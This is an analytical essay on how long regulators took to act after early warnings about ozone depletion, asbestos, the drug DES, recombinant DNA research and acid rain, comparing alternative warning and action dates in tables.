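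Every four years WMO and UNEP publish a joint assessment of the ozone layer. According to WMO's summary of the 2022 edition, ozone should return to its 1980 values by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if current policies remain in place. The level of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way from its peak to the level before the hole appeared. The core report of the next edition is due at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's web page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*. If the 2022 projections hold, the Antarctic ozone layer will recover 92 years after Molina and Rowland's warning and 71 years after governments first agreed on sufficient limits.

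## Asbestos: one material, three diseases and unenforced rules

Scientists warned about CFCs 11 years before anyone reported the ozone hole, whereas the early warnings about asbestos came from people who had already seen sick workers. Even so, Britain did not regulate the dust until 1931 or ban the material until 1999. Asbestos causes several diseases, which doctors linked to it decades apart, so anyone who gives a single date for the warning has chosen one disease, often without saying so.

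Asbestos is a group of fibrous minerals that resist fire and acid and are flexible enough to spin into yarn. Gee and Greenberg report in *Asbestos*, their chapter for the European Environment Agency, that mining of white asbestos (chrysotile) began at Thetford in Canada in 1879, and that within 20 years manufacturers had developed more than 100 products from it. Blue and brown asbestos came later, from mines in other countries. Breathing in the dust can cause asbestosis (an incurable scarring of the lungs), lung cancer and mesothelioma.

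In *Protecting the Workers*, the business historians Tweedale and Hansen (1998) dated the discovery of each disease from a landmark medical article. They also noted when Britain officially recognised each one as an industrial disease, which allowed workers to claim compensation.

| Disease | Usual delay between exposure and illness | Landmark article | British recognition | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
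| Asbestosis | 15 years or more | 1924 | 1931 | 7 |
| Lung cancer | 20 years or more | 1955 | 1985 | 30 |
| Mesothelioma | 30 years or more | 1960 | 1966 | 6 |

Compensation does not reduce exposure to asbestos, but it is useful for comparison because the British government decided on it separately for each disease. The lead time was five times as long for lung cancer as for mesothelioma.

### Asbestosis, from 1898 to 1930

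In their report for 1898, Britain's women factory inspectors listed asbestos work among four dusty trades with an "easily demonstrated danger" to health, and mentioned lung injuries that doctors had attributed to the patients' jobs. Gee and Greenberg credit this passage to Lucy Deane, but Bartrip (1998), in *Too little, too late?*, credits it to her superior, Adelaide Anderson, and quotes Deane separately. Deane wrote that the dust had harmed people wherever it hung in the air in any quantity, and that a medical inspector had found sharp, jagged particles in it under the microscope. The warning dates from 1898 on either account, but if Bartrip is right, two inspectors gave it.

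A year later Montague Murray, a doctor at Charing Cross Hospital in London, saw a 33-year-old man with lung disease who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The man said that ten people had been working in the carding room when he started there and that he was the only one still alive. Murray described the case to a government committee on industrial diseases in 1906. The committee's report came out in 1907, according to Garrison, Morton and Norman's *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography*, so historians can date the case to any of three years. Also in 1906, a French factory inspector named Auribault reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work and described equipment to capture the dust at its source.

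The British committee left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. Murray may have reassured its members when he said that firms now took considerable trouble to keep the dust down. Nobody checked whether the other nine workers had really died.

After experiments on rats in 1911, the Factory Department pressed companies to install exhaust ventilation in dusty processes, but its inquiries of 1912 and 1917 found too little evidence to justify further action. *Asbestos-Related Disorders in Germany* reports that a fatal German case was published in 1914, and *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* reports that American doctors described X-ray changes in 15 people in 1918. Gee and Greenberg report that some American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers by 1918. The insurers had money at stake, so their refusal is good evidence that the hazard was credible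 by that year.

In 1924 the pathologist William Cooke published the case of Nellie Kershaw, who had worked for Turner Brothers Asbestos in Rochdale and died of what her doctor called asbestos poisoning. More cases followed, and in February 1928 Glasgow's medical officer told the Factory Department about another sick asbestos worker. The department opened an inquiry the next month.

Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, examined 363 of the country's roughly 2,200 asbestos factory workers, and the engineer Charles Price studied ways to control the dust. The government laid their report, Merewether and Price (1930), before Parliament on 24 March 1930. According to Gee and Greenberg, its main finding was asbestosis in 66% of workers with 20 years or more in the industry and in none with less than four. Tweedale and Hansen put the figure for the longest-serving group at four in five. In both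 accounts, about a quarter of all the workers examined were ill. The true share was probably higher, because Merewether examined only people still at work and missed those who had left through ill health.

### Was the warning of 1898 credible?

Deane's report meets most of the tests of credibility described earlier. She was a competent observer with medically attributed cases and the beginnings of a mechanism, and she lacked only the agreement of other experts. Officials ignored her and the women inspectors who made similar observations in 1909 and 1910, although, as Gee and Greenberg stress, nobody had refuted them.

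Bartrip thinks historians found these passages only because they knew what to look for. Anderson's remarks on asbestos take up fewer than six lines of the following year's 536-page report. Thomas Oliver's *Dangerous Trades* (1902), an 891-page handbook, mentions asbestos once, and his two later books on the subject leave it out. Edgar Collis, a medical inspector, commented on asbestos in 1910 but didn't mention the disease in his 1915 lectures on dust and the lungs. The industry was also small, with only 3,762 workers even in 1921, and the inspectors had praised some factories' ventilation.

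Morris Greenberg and the legal scholar Nick Wikeley objected to this account. In his reply, *Rejoinder*, Bartrip accepted that inspectors had known of a potential threat since 1898, but maintained that they had seen little sign of illness in the workforce before the mid-1920s. Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Bartrip discloses that Turner & Newall, the parent company of Turner Brothers, supported his historical work and opened its archive to him, while Gee had been a trade union's health and safety adviser.

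Bartrip shows that few people noticed the warning, but not that they had no reason to heed it. How much reason they had depends on the action being considered. A competent reader in 1898 had no grounds for a ban and probably not enough for national rules. But counting the deaths among workers at a few factories would have taken few resources, like removing the handle of the Broad Street pump. Deane wrote that only reliable comparative statistics could prove the harm, and that inspectors lacked the time and opportunity to collect them. She also explained that healthy old workers did not prove the work was safe, because those who had died or fallen ill were no longer there to count.

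The action that the 1898 warning most clearly justified was Merewether's survey, which began in 1928, giving a lead time of 30 years. The lead time falls to 14 years (1898 to 1912) if the earlier inquiries are considered adequate. Thomas Legge, who had made the microscope examination as medical inspector, later wrote that officials had "badly missed" opportunities to discover and prevent the disease. Bartrip does not treat this as a confession of neglect because Legge added that he was looking back with later knowledge.

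### Lung cancer and mesothelioma

In 1932 an investigator named Tage told the Trades Union Congress about three workers in London who had both asbestosis and cancer. Bartrip dismisses him as an unqualified opportunist who only suggested an investigation. But from 1935, doctors in the United States and Britain published similar cases. Such reports could show that the two diseases occurred together, but not how often they would do so by chance.

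German authorities accepted in 1938 that asbestos caused lung cancer, and began to compensate workers in 1943. In Britain the best evidence came from Richard Doll, an epidemiologist whom Turner Brothers asked to study its Rochdale workers. Doll reported in 1955 that workers with at least 20 years' exposure had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. Gee and Greenberg say the directors tried to suppress the result. Bartrip emphasises that the company had assisted the research, which is compatible with Gee and Greenberg's account.

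British compensation in 1985 came 50 years after the case reports of 1935 and 30 years after Doll's study of 1955, so the lead time depends on which counts as the warning. Even then, the government compensated only workers who also had asbestosis. As smoking spread, doctors could more easily blame a worker's lung cancer on cigarettes, although asbestos made smoking far more dangerous. In a later study that Gee and Greenberg cite, asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by five, smoking alone by ten, and the two together by more than 50. Germany had made its decision when lung cancer was still fairly rare.

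Mesothelioma was easier to attribute to asbestos because hardly anything else causes it. In 1955 a South African doctor, Sleggs, noticed several cases near asbestos mines and sent samples to the pathologist Wagner. They traced the histories of 47 patients by talking to relatives and colleagues, and found earlier contact with asbestos in all but two. Some had only played on waste dumps as children. Wagner and his colleagues published this in 1960. A few months of exposure seemed enough to cause the disease, which appeared about 40 years later on average.

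Most experts had accepted the link by 1964. That October, Irving Selikoff and Muriel Newhouse presented the most persuasive studies at a conference in New York. Selikoff used union records because an asbestos company had refused him access to its own. Of 392 insulation workers with at least 20 years' exposure, 339 had asbestosis and some had mesothelioma. Newhouse studied 76 mesothelioma patients in London. More than half had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, and a third of the rest had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory.

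The long delay before illness also gave companies a recurring excuse. Factories became less dusty, so the workers who fell ill had always breathed worse air than the current workforce, and managers could say that the problem was over. Nobody could test that claim for another 20 to 40 years, and by then conditions had usually changed again. Murray's remark to the 1906 committee is an early example of this claim.

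### What the 1931 rules achieved

The Home Office issued its Asbestos Industry Regulations, the world's first regulations on asbestos dust, on 31 December 1931, 21 months after Parliament received Merewether and Price's report. Subtracting the calendar years gives one year instead. The rules came into force on 1 March 1932, although some sections started 6 or 12 months later.

Employers had to provide exhaust ventilation or breathing apparatus wherever there was more dust than in a particular kind of spinning. Merewether had found relatively little disease among spinners and believed that lower levels of dust would prevent asbestosis from developing fully within a working lifetime. The rules exempted occasional exposure and work aboard ships. The government also set up compulsory medical examinations, but only for people in listed processes. At Turner Brothers' Rochdale works, these covered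 about 500 people, half the workforce. Insulation workers, among whom Selikoff later found so much disease, were not included.

Tweedale and Hansen quote a Turner & Newall director who wrote in 1932 of "stretching the regulations to suit our own ends". That year Merewether found that packers and storekeepers were also at risk and recommended examining them too. The manufacturers met in advance to organise their resistance.

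Inspectors brought only two prosecutions under the rules between 1931 and 1968. So few prosecutions could mean that inspectors were lax or that companies obeyed. Bartrip favours the second explanation. Merewether praised the industry's cooperation in 1942, and Doll concluded in 1955 that both asbestosis and the associated lung cancer had become less common as fewer men had worked in the old conditions. Bartrip also points out that recorded deaths from asbestosis in 1957 (18) were only double those of 1931, although asbestos imports had grown more than sevenfold, so recorded deaths per tonne imported had fallen by over 70%.

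That comparison makes the rules look more effective than they were. Most of the people who died in 1957 had breathed the dust at least 15 years earlier, when factories handled less asbestos, so their deaths should be compared with the tonnage from those earlier years. Greenberg and Wikeley complained that Bartrip had ignored this delay and that officials had missed many deaths. Bartrip conceded that, with hindsight, the undercount was a reasonable conjecture.

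There is also direct evidence of poor enforcement at the Cape company's Acre Mill plant in Yorkshire. In the 1970s a member of parliament complained that inspectors had not applied the 1931 rules there. The Parliamentary Ombudsman, who handles complaints against government departments, investigated and strongly criticised the inspectors. The rules probably reduced exposure in the dustiest rooms of the better factories and did much less elsewhere. It is therefore doubtful that effective action dates from 1931, although that year is a sound date for the formal act.

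### From the 1969 rules to the European bans

Britain revised its asbestos rules in 1969, five years after experts accepted the evidence on mesothelioma and a few years after the press brought the subject to public attention. The new limit for factories was 2 million fibres per cubic metre of air, but officials set it without considering mesothelioma or lung cancer. The epidemiologist Julian Peto later associated that limit with asbestosis in one worker in ten. Less dust probably prevented some cancers, but 1969 is a poor action date for mesothelioma because the rules did not address that disease and neglected the people who used asbestos products.

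A government inquiry recommended a lower limit in 1979, but ministers carried out its proposals only after a 1982 television documentary about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old who had contracted mesothelioma after working at Acre Mill for a few months. By 1984 the limit for white asbestos was 0.5 million fibres per cubic metre, a quarter of the 1969 figure. In 1986 the World Health Organization's cancer agency concluded that white, blue and brown asbestos all cause cancer and that none has a known safe level, so no exposure limit could then count as sufficient action in the strict sense.

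France banned asbestos in 1997. Gee and Greenberg write that Britain adopted a ban in 1998 that took effect in 1999, alongside a European Union ban that member states had to comply with by 2005. Canada, a major producer, challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization and lost in 2000, then lost again on appeal in 2001.

The bans came after most of the reduction in asbestos use. British imports fell by more than 99% between 1973 and 1998, from 190,000 tonnes to 1,840 tonnes, Bartrip reports. Taking Britain's 1999 ban as the action date therefore misses 25 years in which asbestos use almost ended. In Sweden, imports were already declining rapidly in the early 1970s, and the authorities banned blue asbestos in 1973, according to *The Tale of Asbestos in Sweden 1972–1986*. But lower imports did not affect the asbestos already in buildings.

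### The American ban and its limits

In the United States, EPA first tried to phase out most asbestos products in 1989. Two years later the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, largely struck down the rule because EPA had not shown that its approach was the "least burdensome". Congress removed that requirement in 2016 (Bergeson & Campbell, *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge*, 2025). In March 2024 EPA banned the remaining uses of white asbestos, the only type still in commercial use in the country.

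In June 2025 the agency asked the court to suspend the litigation while it reconsidered parts of this rule. Three weeks later it dropped the plan, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025). On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the ban, some arguing that it went too far and others that it did not go far enough. Judge Engelhardt (2026) explained in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* that none of the challengers had established standing, a concrete injury that entitled them to sue.

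The ban therefore remains in place, but the judges did not decide whether it was lawful. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* notes that another panel of the same court had recently struck down EPA's similar rule on the solvent methylene chloride. Gelman's *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (2026) describes this as the first asbestos ban under the Toxic Substances Control Act to survive an appeal.

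The ban is also partial. Rodgers (2026) reports in *Advocates Hail Industry's Drop of Key Asbestos Ban Challenge* that it covers one of six types of asbestos fibre and gives some producers up to 12 years to comply. The ban does not regulate old asbestos in buildings.

### From one year to 126

| Warning date | Action date | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Merewether and Price's report, 1930 | British rules adopted, 1931 | 1 |
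| Deane's report, 1898 | British rules adopted, 1931 | 33 |
| Experts accept the link with mesothelioma, 1964 | British ban in force, 1999 | 35 |
| Deane's report, 1898 | British ban in force, 1999 | 101 |
| Deane's report, 1898 | American ban adopted, 2024 | 126 |

The one-year figure is evidence that British officials could regulate quickly once they had a proper survey, but not that the regulations worked. The 33-year figure, counted from Deane's report to the same rules, mostly measures a failure to investigate, because 30 of those years passed before Merewether began his survey.

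The 35 years from 1964 to 1999 are the best evidence of slow regulation, because experts had already agreed on the cause of the disease that the ban addressed. Substitutes for most uses were available by the 1970s. But imports collapsed during those years, so asbestos use was far below its earlier level for part of the period.

The 101-year figure counts from a warning in 1898 about damaged lungs to a ban that rests largely on cancers nobody had then linked to asbestos. Gee and Greenberg answer this objection well by arguing that stricter dust control against asbestosis would also have reduced the later cancers. The figure fairly measures how long Britain kept using a material that inspectors had called harmful. It overstates how long the government ignored proof of cancer by a factor of about two or three, depending on the cancer and the evidence required.

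Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.* argues that Americans took 126 years to heed Deane's warning. That count starts with a British factory inspector and ends with an American regulator. Starting with the American insurers in 1918 gives 106 years to the 2024 ban. Starting with Deane and stopping at EPA's 1989 rule gives 91, but the court threw out most of that rule. If some producers use the full 12 years allowed for compliance, the last uses covered by the ban will end in about 2036, 138 years after Deane's report. The American figures still show how much time a court defeat can add, since EPA's two bans came 35 years apart.

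A Dutch estimate better shows the harm from delay. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993, and its government expected 52,600 victims between 1969 and 2030. According to a 1999 study for Greenpeace Netherlands, which Gee and Greenberg cite, a ban in 1965 would have spared about 34,000 of them, or 65%. That is roughly 1,200 people for each of the 28 years between the two dates. The earlier ban would also have saved 41 billion of an expected 67 billion guilders in building and compensation costs.

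Greenpeace was campaigning on the issue, and a complete ban in 1965 would have met serious opposition. As late as 1967 the *Lancet*, a leading medical journal, called outlawing asbestos in all circumstances "ludicrous". But the estimate has a more defensible starting date than the 126-year figure, because it measures delay after most experts had accepted the evidence on mesothelioma, not after the first report of harm. The other 18,600 people would have fallen ill even with a ban in 1965. Some of them might have escaped if governments had acted on the reports of 1898 and 1906.

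## Two fast responses: the drug DES and recombinant DNA

Britain regulated asbestos dust 33 years after factory inspectors first warned about it. The American drug regulator acted on DES, a drug for pregnant women, only seven months after doctors linked it to cancer. Molecular biologists suspended some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined together from different organisms) before anyone had come to harm. The response to recombinant DNA looks fast from almost any starting date. But researchers had reported in 1938 that DES caused cancer in animals, and counting from that year, the regulator took 33 years to act, as long as Britain took with asbestos.

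### DES and its rival starting dates

DES, or diethylstilboestrol, is a synthetic oestrogen that Charles Dodds and his colleagues first made in 1938. Dolores Ibarreta and Shanna Swan, who wrote its history for the European Environment Agency, report that it was cheap and unpatented, and that companies sold it under more than 200 brand names. In the 1940s many doctors gave DES to pregnant women because they believed that falling oestrogen levels caused miscarriages, though the fall is actually a consequence of miscarriage. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved this use in 1947. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) estimates that 4.8 million pregnant women took the drug in the United States alone.

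In 1970 Arthur Herbst and a colleague reported a rare vaginal cancer in seven young women. Doctors at their hospital had never seen it in that age group. After an eighth case appeared, Herbst's team compared the patients with 32 other women, four for each patient, and published the results in April 1971. The mothers of seven of the eight patients had taken DES while pregnant, and none of the other women's mothers had.

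The study was small, but coincidence is a very poor explanation for its result. In seven of the eight groups of five, exactly one woman had a mother who took DES, and she was always the patient. If the drug had no connection with the cancer, she would have been the patient one time in five, so the probability of this happening in all seven groups is

*(1/5)⁷ = 1/78,125*.

A second study confirmed the link within months. In November 1971 the FDA told doctors not to give DES to pregnant women.

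Researchers reported in 1938, the year DES was discovered, that it caused cancer in laboratory animals, and others reported the same in 1939 and 1941. Dodds had co-written a paper on sex hormones and cancer-producing compounds in 1933. But the animal studies came out before doctors began giving the drug to pregnant women, and they provided little evidence of what it might do to a daughter 20 years later. A competent reader in 1938 had good reason to demand long-term safety tests, which nobody carried out, but much less reason to expect the specific harm Herbst found. The 33-year lead time is therefore a fair measure of how long people used a suspect drug without testing it properly, but it exaggerates how long they ignored a known danger to children.

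In 1948, the physician Bernard Laplan wrote that he thought DES worked, but he warned that such high doses might have latent effects on the infant's reproductive and hormonal systems, citing animal experiments. He also advised against giving it to women with a family history of cancer. Of the early texts that Ibarreta and Swan cite, his warning is the best candidate for the first hypothesis about the children, and it gives a lead time of 23 years to the FDA's decision. Many of Laplan's readers would have assumed that the placenta protected the fetus. That assumption became untenable only in the early 1960s, after thalidomide, another drug given to pregnant women, had caused severe limb defects.

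### A reason to stop that was not a warning

In 1953 William Dieckmann and his colleagues published a large trial comparing DES with a placebo in pregnant women. They found no significant difference in miscarriages or other complications, and a smaller trial reached the same conclusion. Neither team warned of harm to the child. But no risk is justified if a drug has no benefit, and regulators already knew that DES caused cancer in animals. Counting from 1953, the lead time is 18 years.

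Ibarreta and Swan think the FDA's 1947 approval might have been defensible on the evidence of the time, but that exposing women to the drug after 1953 was unjustified. Of the early starting dates, 1953 is the most convincing, because it doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the cancers. Doctors did face pressure to keep prescribing DES. Two who found it ineffective in 1952 wrote that it took "a courageous physician" to refuse it to patients who had read about its virtues in magazines. One manufacturer recommended its product for all pregnancies, even for women who had never miscarried.

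The trial's published data also contained a warning that nobody recognised until 1978, when Brackbill and Berendes reanalysed the data and found that DES had increased the risk of miscarriage and of the other outcomes it was supposed to prevent. They used methods that had been available in 1953, when the data were published. The FDA acted in 1971, so the lead time is 18 years if the warning dates from the data and −7 years if it dates from the correct analysis.

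The date of Herbst's study depended a good deal on luck. Fewer than one in 1,000 exposed daughters developed the cancer. Several of those who did came to Massachusetts General Hospital because Olive and George Smith, early advocates of DES, had carried out experiments there and many local women had taken the drug. If the patients had gone to different hospitals, doctors might never have noticed the connection, or might not have noticed it until 1981. If the FDA had then acted within seven months, as it did before, the lead time from observed harm would have been equally short, even though doctors would have prescribed a useless and dangerous drug for ten more years.

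### When did the world stop using DES?

The FDA's decision applied only in the United States. In 1974 the Dutch health ministry advised against using DES in pregnancy, and in 1977 the French authorities put a warning on its label. Spanish doctors may have used it until 1983. The chronology at the end of Ibarreta and Swan's chapter gives 1985 for the last reported use by pregnant women anywhere, but their text says that doctors in Mexico, Uganda and Poland still prescribed it in the early 1990s. If the text is right, withdrawal was not complete in 1990, so any lead time measured to 1990 is a minimum.

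| Event taken as the warning | FDA decision, 1971 | French label, 1977 | Still in use somewhere, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in animals, 1938 | 33 | 39 | at least 52 |
| Laplan's warning about infants, 1948 | 23 | 29 | at least 42 |
| Trial finds no benefit, 1953 | 18 | 24 | at least 37 |
| Herbst's study, April 1971 | 0 (7 months) | 6 | at least 19 |

The bottom row is in some ways more damning than the top one. In 1938 regulators had only animal studies, whereas the French authorities had a clear human study, a second one that confirmed it, and the American decision as a precedent. They still took six years to act, and Spain may have taken 12.

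A survey for the European Commission, published in 1991, dates the end of DES prescribing in Belgium to 1965, six years before Herbst's study. The researchers relied on questionnaires, so the date may be wrong. If it is right, Belgian doctors must have given up DES for some reason other than that study, perhaps because the drug did not work.

The measured reduction comes much later if it is counted in cancers. Diagnoses in the United States rose and fell about 20 years behind sales of the drug, so the full effect of the 1971 decision on cancers would have appeared only around 1991. The cancer was also the rarest of the injuries. Follow-up studies found that malformations of the cervix and uterus were common among exposed daughters, who also had more miscarriages and premature births. Researchers established most of this after 1971, so the FDA acted before several of the drug's harms had been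 observed.

### Recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1976

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, attended a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. She told the class that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. One of the teachers, Robert Pollack, feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread a cancer-causing gene among people, and he telephoned Berg to urge him to stop.

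*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Berg saw no real danger at first, but that the laboratory dropped the experiment after Mertz told him she would not go ahead. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) places the objection after Berg's group had built its first recombinant molecule, which it dates to 1972. Yi's chronology is more reliable, because he traces Mertz's work month by month and shows that she had prepared only one of the two ingredients when she left for the course.

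Biologists had worried about genetic engineering before then. In 1969 James Shapiro and Jonathan Beckwith isolated a single bacterial gene and warned the public about where such work might lead. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* traces the American and German debates back to hopes and fears of the 1960s. But Shapiro and Beckwith's statement is at best a precursor of Pollack's warning, because they were worried about people manipulating human genes and he was worried about an infection.

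Pollack understood the biology and had a plausible mechanism, but no evidence. That was enough to justify postponing one experiment but hardly a worldwide halt, which nobody proposed in 1971. His warning was also private, so it does not count as a first hypothesis, though it soon became more widely known. That summer Berg lectured on his plans at a school in Erice, Sicily, and about 80 people discussed the hazards until midnight (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*). In September 1972 some fifty molecular biologists discussed them again one evening near Basel.

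The first published warning came out of the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in June 1973. Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to join DNA from different organisms, one that would soon let many more laboratories do so. The participants voted overwhelmingly to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and by a smaller majority to make their letter public. *Science* published the letter that September. In it, the two chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote that the new hybrids "may prove hazardous to laboratory workers and to the public".

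The academy asked Berg to form a committee. In July 1974 its members, including Boyer, published a letter asking scientists worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment: those that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and those that would put genes from animal viruses into material that could infect bacteria. They also asked NIH to draw up guidelines and called for an international meeting. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, says that everyone observed the moratorium, although many scientists disliked it.

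The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 24–27 February 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The participants agreed to resume most of the research under strict precautions. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they wanted scientists to plan containment as part of each experiment and match it to the estimated risk. They considered a few experiments too dangerous to do at all. NIH issued its guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its funding, but companies could choose whether to follow them.

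| Event taken as the warning | Moratorium, 1974 | Asilomar meeting, 1975 | NIH guidelines, 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollack's objection, 1971 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Singer and Söll's letter, 1973 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Berg committee's letter, 1974 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The lead times run from zero to five years. Starting with Shapiro and Beckwith in 1969 would raise the maximum to seven. The zero means very little, because the letter of July 1974 was both the warning and the action. The ten months between the publication of Singer and Söll's letter and the moratorium are more informative. Mertz's decision to drop her experiment could also count as an action. It came within months of Pollack's objection and three years before the moratorium.

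The range is narrow partly because the technology was so new. A Stanford student, Peter Lobban, proposed joining genes from different organisms in November 1969, and Grace found no sign that anyone had foreseen the technique many years ahead, so historians could not search old journals for a warning from the 1930s, as they did for DES. The field was also small, and the people who raised the alarm were planning the experiments themselves. They wanted to write their own rules before the government did. At Asilomar a law professor, Roger Dworkin, frightened many of them by explaining how they might be liable if someone fell ill, and they accepted restrictions the next day.

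Some Europeans suspected the Americans' motives. Charles Weissmann, who directed a molecular biology institute in Zurich, reported in 1975 that a colleague had accused the Americans of using the moratorium to keep others out while they continued their own research. Weissmann, as quoted by Cassata and de Chadarevian, was unsure whether the accusation was fair. The moratorium applied to everyone, so the accusation was probably wrong about the deferred experiments.

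### Dating an effective action when the harm never comes

DES injured people, so doctors could in principle count the injuries and see when they declined. No one has recorded an outbreak caused by recombinant DNA, so there is no date of observed harm and no measured reduction. One therefore cannot divide the lead time into the years before and after the harm appeared, as one can for CFCs. Sufficient action has no useful date either. If the hazard was always negligible, the world was already at a safe level in 1971, and doing nothing would have been sufficient.

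The number of risky experiments scientists gave up in 1974 would measure their obedience, not how well they protected the public. It is also uncertain how fully scientists obeyed the rules after 1976. Grace quotes David Baltimore, one of the organisers, as saying that everyone in industry obeyed every recommendation of the NIH advisory committee. Yi describes a breach of the rules at the University of California, San Francisco, during the race to clone the insulin gene. Both may be right, since the breach took place at a university. A better measure of protection would be how often harmless laboratory organisms escaped before and after Asilomar. Grace suggests something like this but did not attempt it.

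No harm follows a precaution that works or one that nobody needed, so people can agree on every date and still differ on whether Asilomar was a success or a false alarm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced Grace's study in *New report* (2015), which notes that people sometimes cite the conference as a case of scientists who foresaw a danger and reduced it. The institute works on risks from artificial intelligence and wanted to know whether the story was true. Berg also calls the conference a success, crediting it with identifying, evaluating and mitigating the "perceived risks", winning the public's trust and allowing the research to flourish.

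Others thought from early on that the alarm was excessive. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter but soon changed his mind. At Asilomar he voted against the organisers' statement, as did Joshua Lederberg and Stanley Cohen, who had also signed the letter. Cohen later complained that the meeting had become "a sort of witch hunt" in which people were afraid to disagree, and Boyer called it a nightmare. The precautions were also costly. Cassata and de Chadarevian report that the European Molecular Biology Laboratory built a high-risk containment facility in Heidelberg, which soon became obsolete when governments relaxed the rules.

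The two sides are closer on the facts than their language suggests. Berg himself writes that those who saw no risk turned out to be right, and that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of experiments without incident. The relaxation of the guidelines makes this more informative than the quiet years under the original rules. If strict containment had been holding back a serious hazard, accidents should have followed once most experiments no longer needed it. Suppose that each experiment has the same small probability *p* of causing an outbreak. The chance of seeing none in *n* experiments is

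*(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)*.

For 100 million experiments and a risk of three in 100 million, this comes to e⁻³, or about 5%, so the average risk is probably below three in 100 million. The calculation can't rule out danger in the few experiments that the guidelines prohibited, since hardly anyone did them, and it holds only if people would have noticed an outbreak and traced it to its source. But for ordinary recombinant DNA research, the evidence now clearly suggests that the feared hazard was negligible.

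The scientists may still have been right to act. As Grace points out, someone who thinks a disaster has a 1% chance of happening may sensibly pay to prevent it, even though the money will usually turn out to have been unnecessary. She reports that scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better. She found no strong evidence of a near-disaster, and no strong argument for safety that the earlier scientists had overlooked. Since most of the relevant scientists of the time thought the risk worth acting on, she tentatively sides with them. Her view is reasonable for the moratorium, which delayed some experiments by months. It is less clearly right for the most expensive containment measures, because European scientists were still discussing how to test the risks experimentally in September 1976, after NIH had issued its guidelines.

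The episode had one benefit that did not depend on the original fear. Many biochemists had entered the field without learning to handle microbes safely, and Asilomar made them learn. If anyone had recorded laboratory infections before and after 1975, a drop might have provided an action date, though for an older and more ordinary hazard.

It is harder to judge whether the precautions would have worked against a dangerous organism. The organisers relied partly on weakened strains of *E. coli* that were supposed to die outside the laboratory, but these proved hardier than expected. Grace imagines that organisms escape about once a month and that safety procedures halve the rate. The procedures would prevent half the harm if each escape caused only a brief stomach ache, but if a single escape would devastate civilisation, they would delay the disaster by about a month.

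## Sulphur dioxide and carbon dioxide: treaties compared with emission cuts

European governments adopted the Helsinki Protocol on sulphur dioxide in 1985, five years after northern Europe's emissions had peaked. They and most other governments adopted a climate convention in 1992, but 34 years later the world's carbon dioxide emissions were still at a record high. Measuring the time from warning to treaty therefore makes the response to sulphur dioxide look slower than it was and the response to carbon dioxide look much faster. Measuring to the fall in emissions avoids this problem, but emissions can also fall for reasons unrelated to the warning.

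### One gas, two hazards

Sulphur dioxide (SO₂) forms when people burn coal or oil that contains sulphur. It damages lungs near the source and makes rain and snow acidic further away, which can kill the fish in lakes and rivers. The lung damage and the acidification have different warning dates.

In December 1952 a mixture of fog and coal smoke killed more than 2,000 people in London in a week, according to Arne Semb's chapter for the European Environment Agency. There had been worse smogs in London, and the air was slowly improving, but after the war the public would no longer tolerate them. Parliament responded with a Clean Air Act that targeted smoke but did little about sulphur. Inspectors relied mainly on tall chimneys to keep SO₂ away from people. A second smog killed about 800 people in 1962.

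The chimneys improved the air at street level. But Europe was burning more and more fuel, and power stations released sulphur dioxide from chimneys over 100 metres tall, so the wind carried it further. An action that was effective in protecting Londoners' lungs therefore helped cause acid rain in Scandinavia. The lead times below are for acid rain only.

### Acid rain, from 1967 to 1994

Scandinavians noted damage to their lakes as early as the 1920s, according to Isaksen's *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?* (2018), and Germans had argued about the causes of forest damage since the nineteenth century. These observations are at most precursors, because acid rain became an international problem through the claim that the pollution came from other countries, and few people paid attention to that idea before the 1960s.

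The Swedish scientist Svante Odén made the claim in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* on 24 October 1967 and in a long report the following year. He used rain chemistry measurements that colleagues had collected across Europe since the 1950s to show that rain was becoming more acidic. He attributed this to growing SO₂ emissions and connected it with the acidification of Swedish rivers. Semb dates the warning to 1968 in his chronology, but the newspaper article was published earlier.

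Odén had a mechanism and good data, though Semb describes his statements about the implications as sweeping. Nobody had yet worked out how much of the acid in a Norwegian lake came from British power stations. A competent reader in 1967 had good reason to fund a study of that question, but weaker reason to make power companies install expensive equipment. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) began such a study with 11 of its members in 1972. Its 1977 report estimated how much sulphur each country sent to and received from its neighbours. Isaksen dates the broader scientific consensus to the research of those five years.

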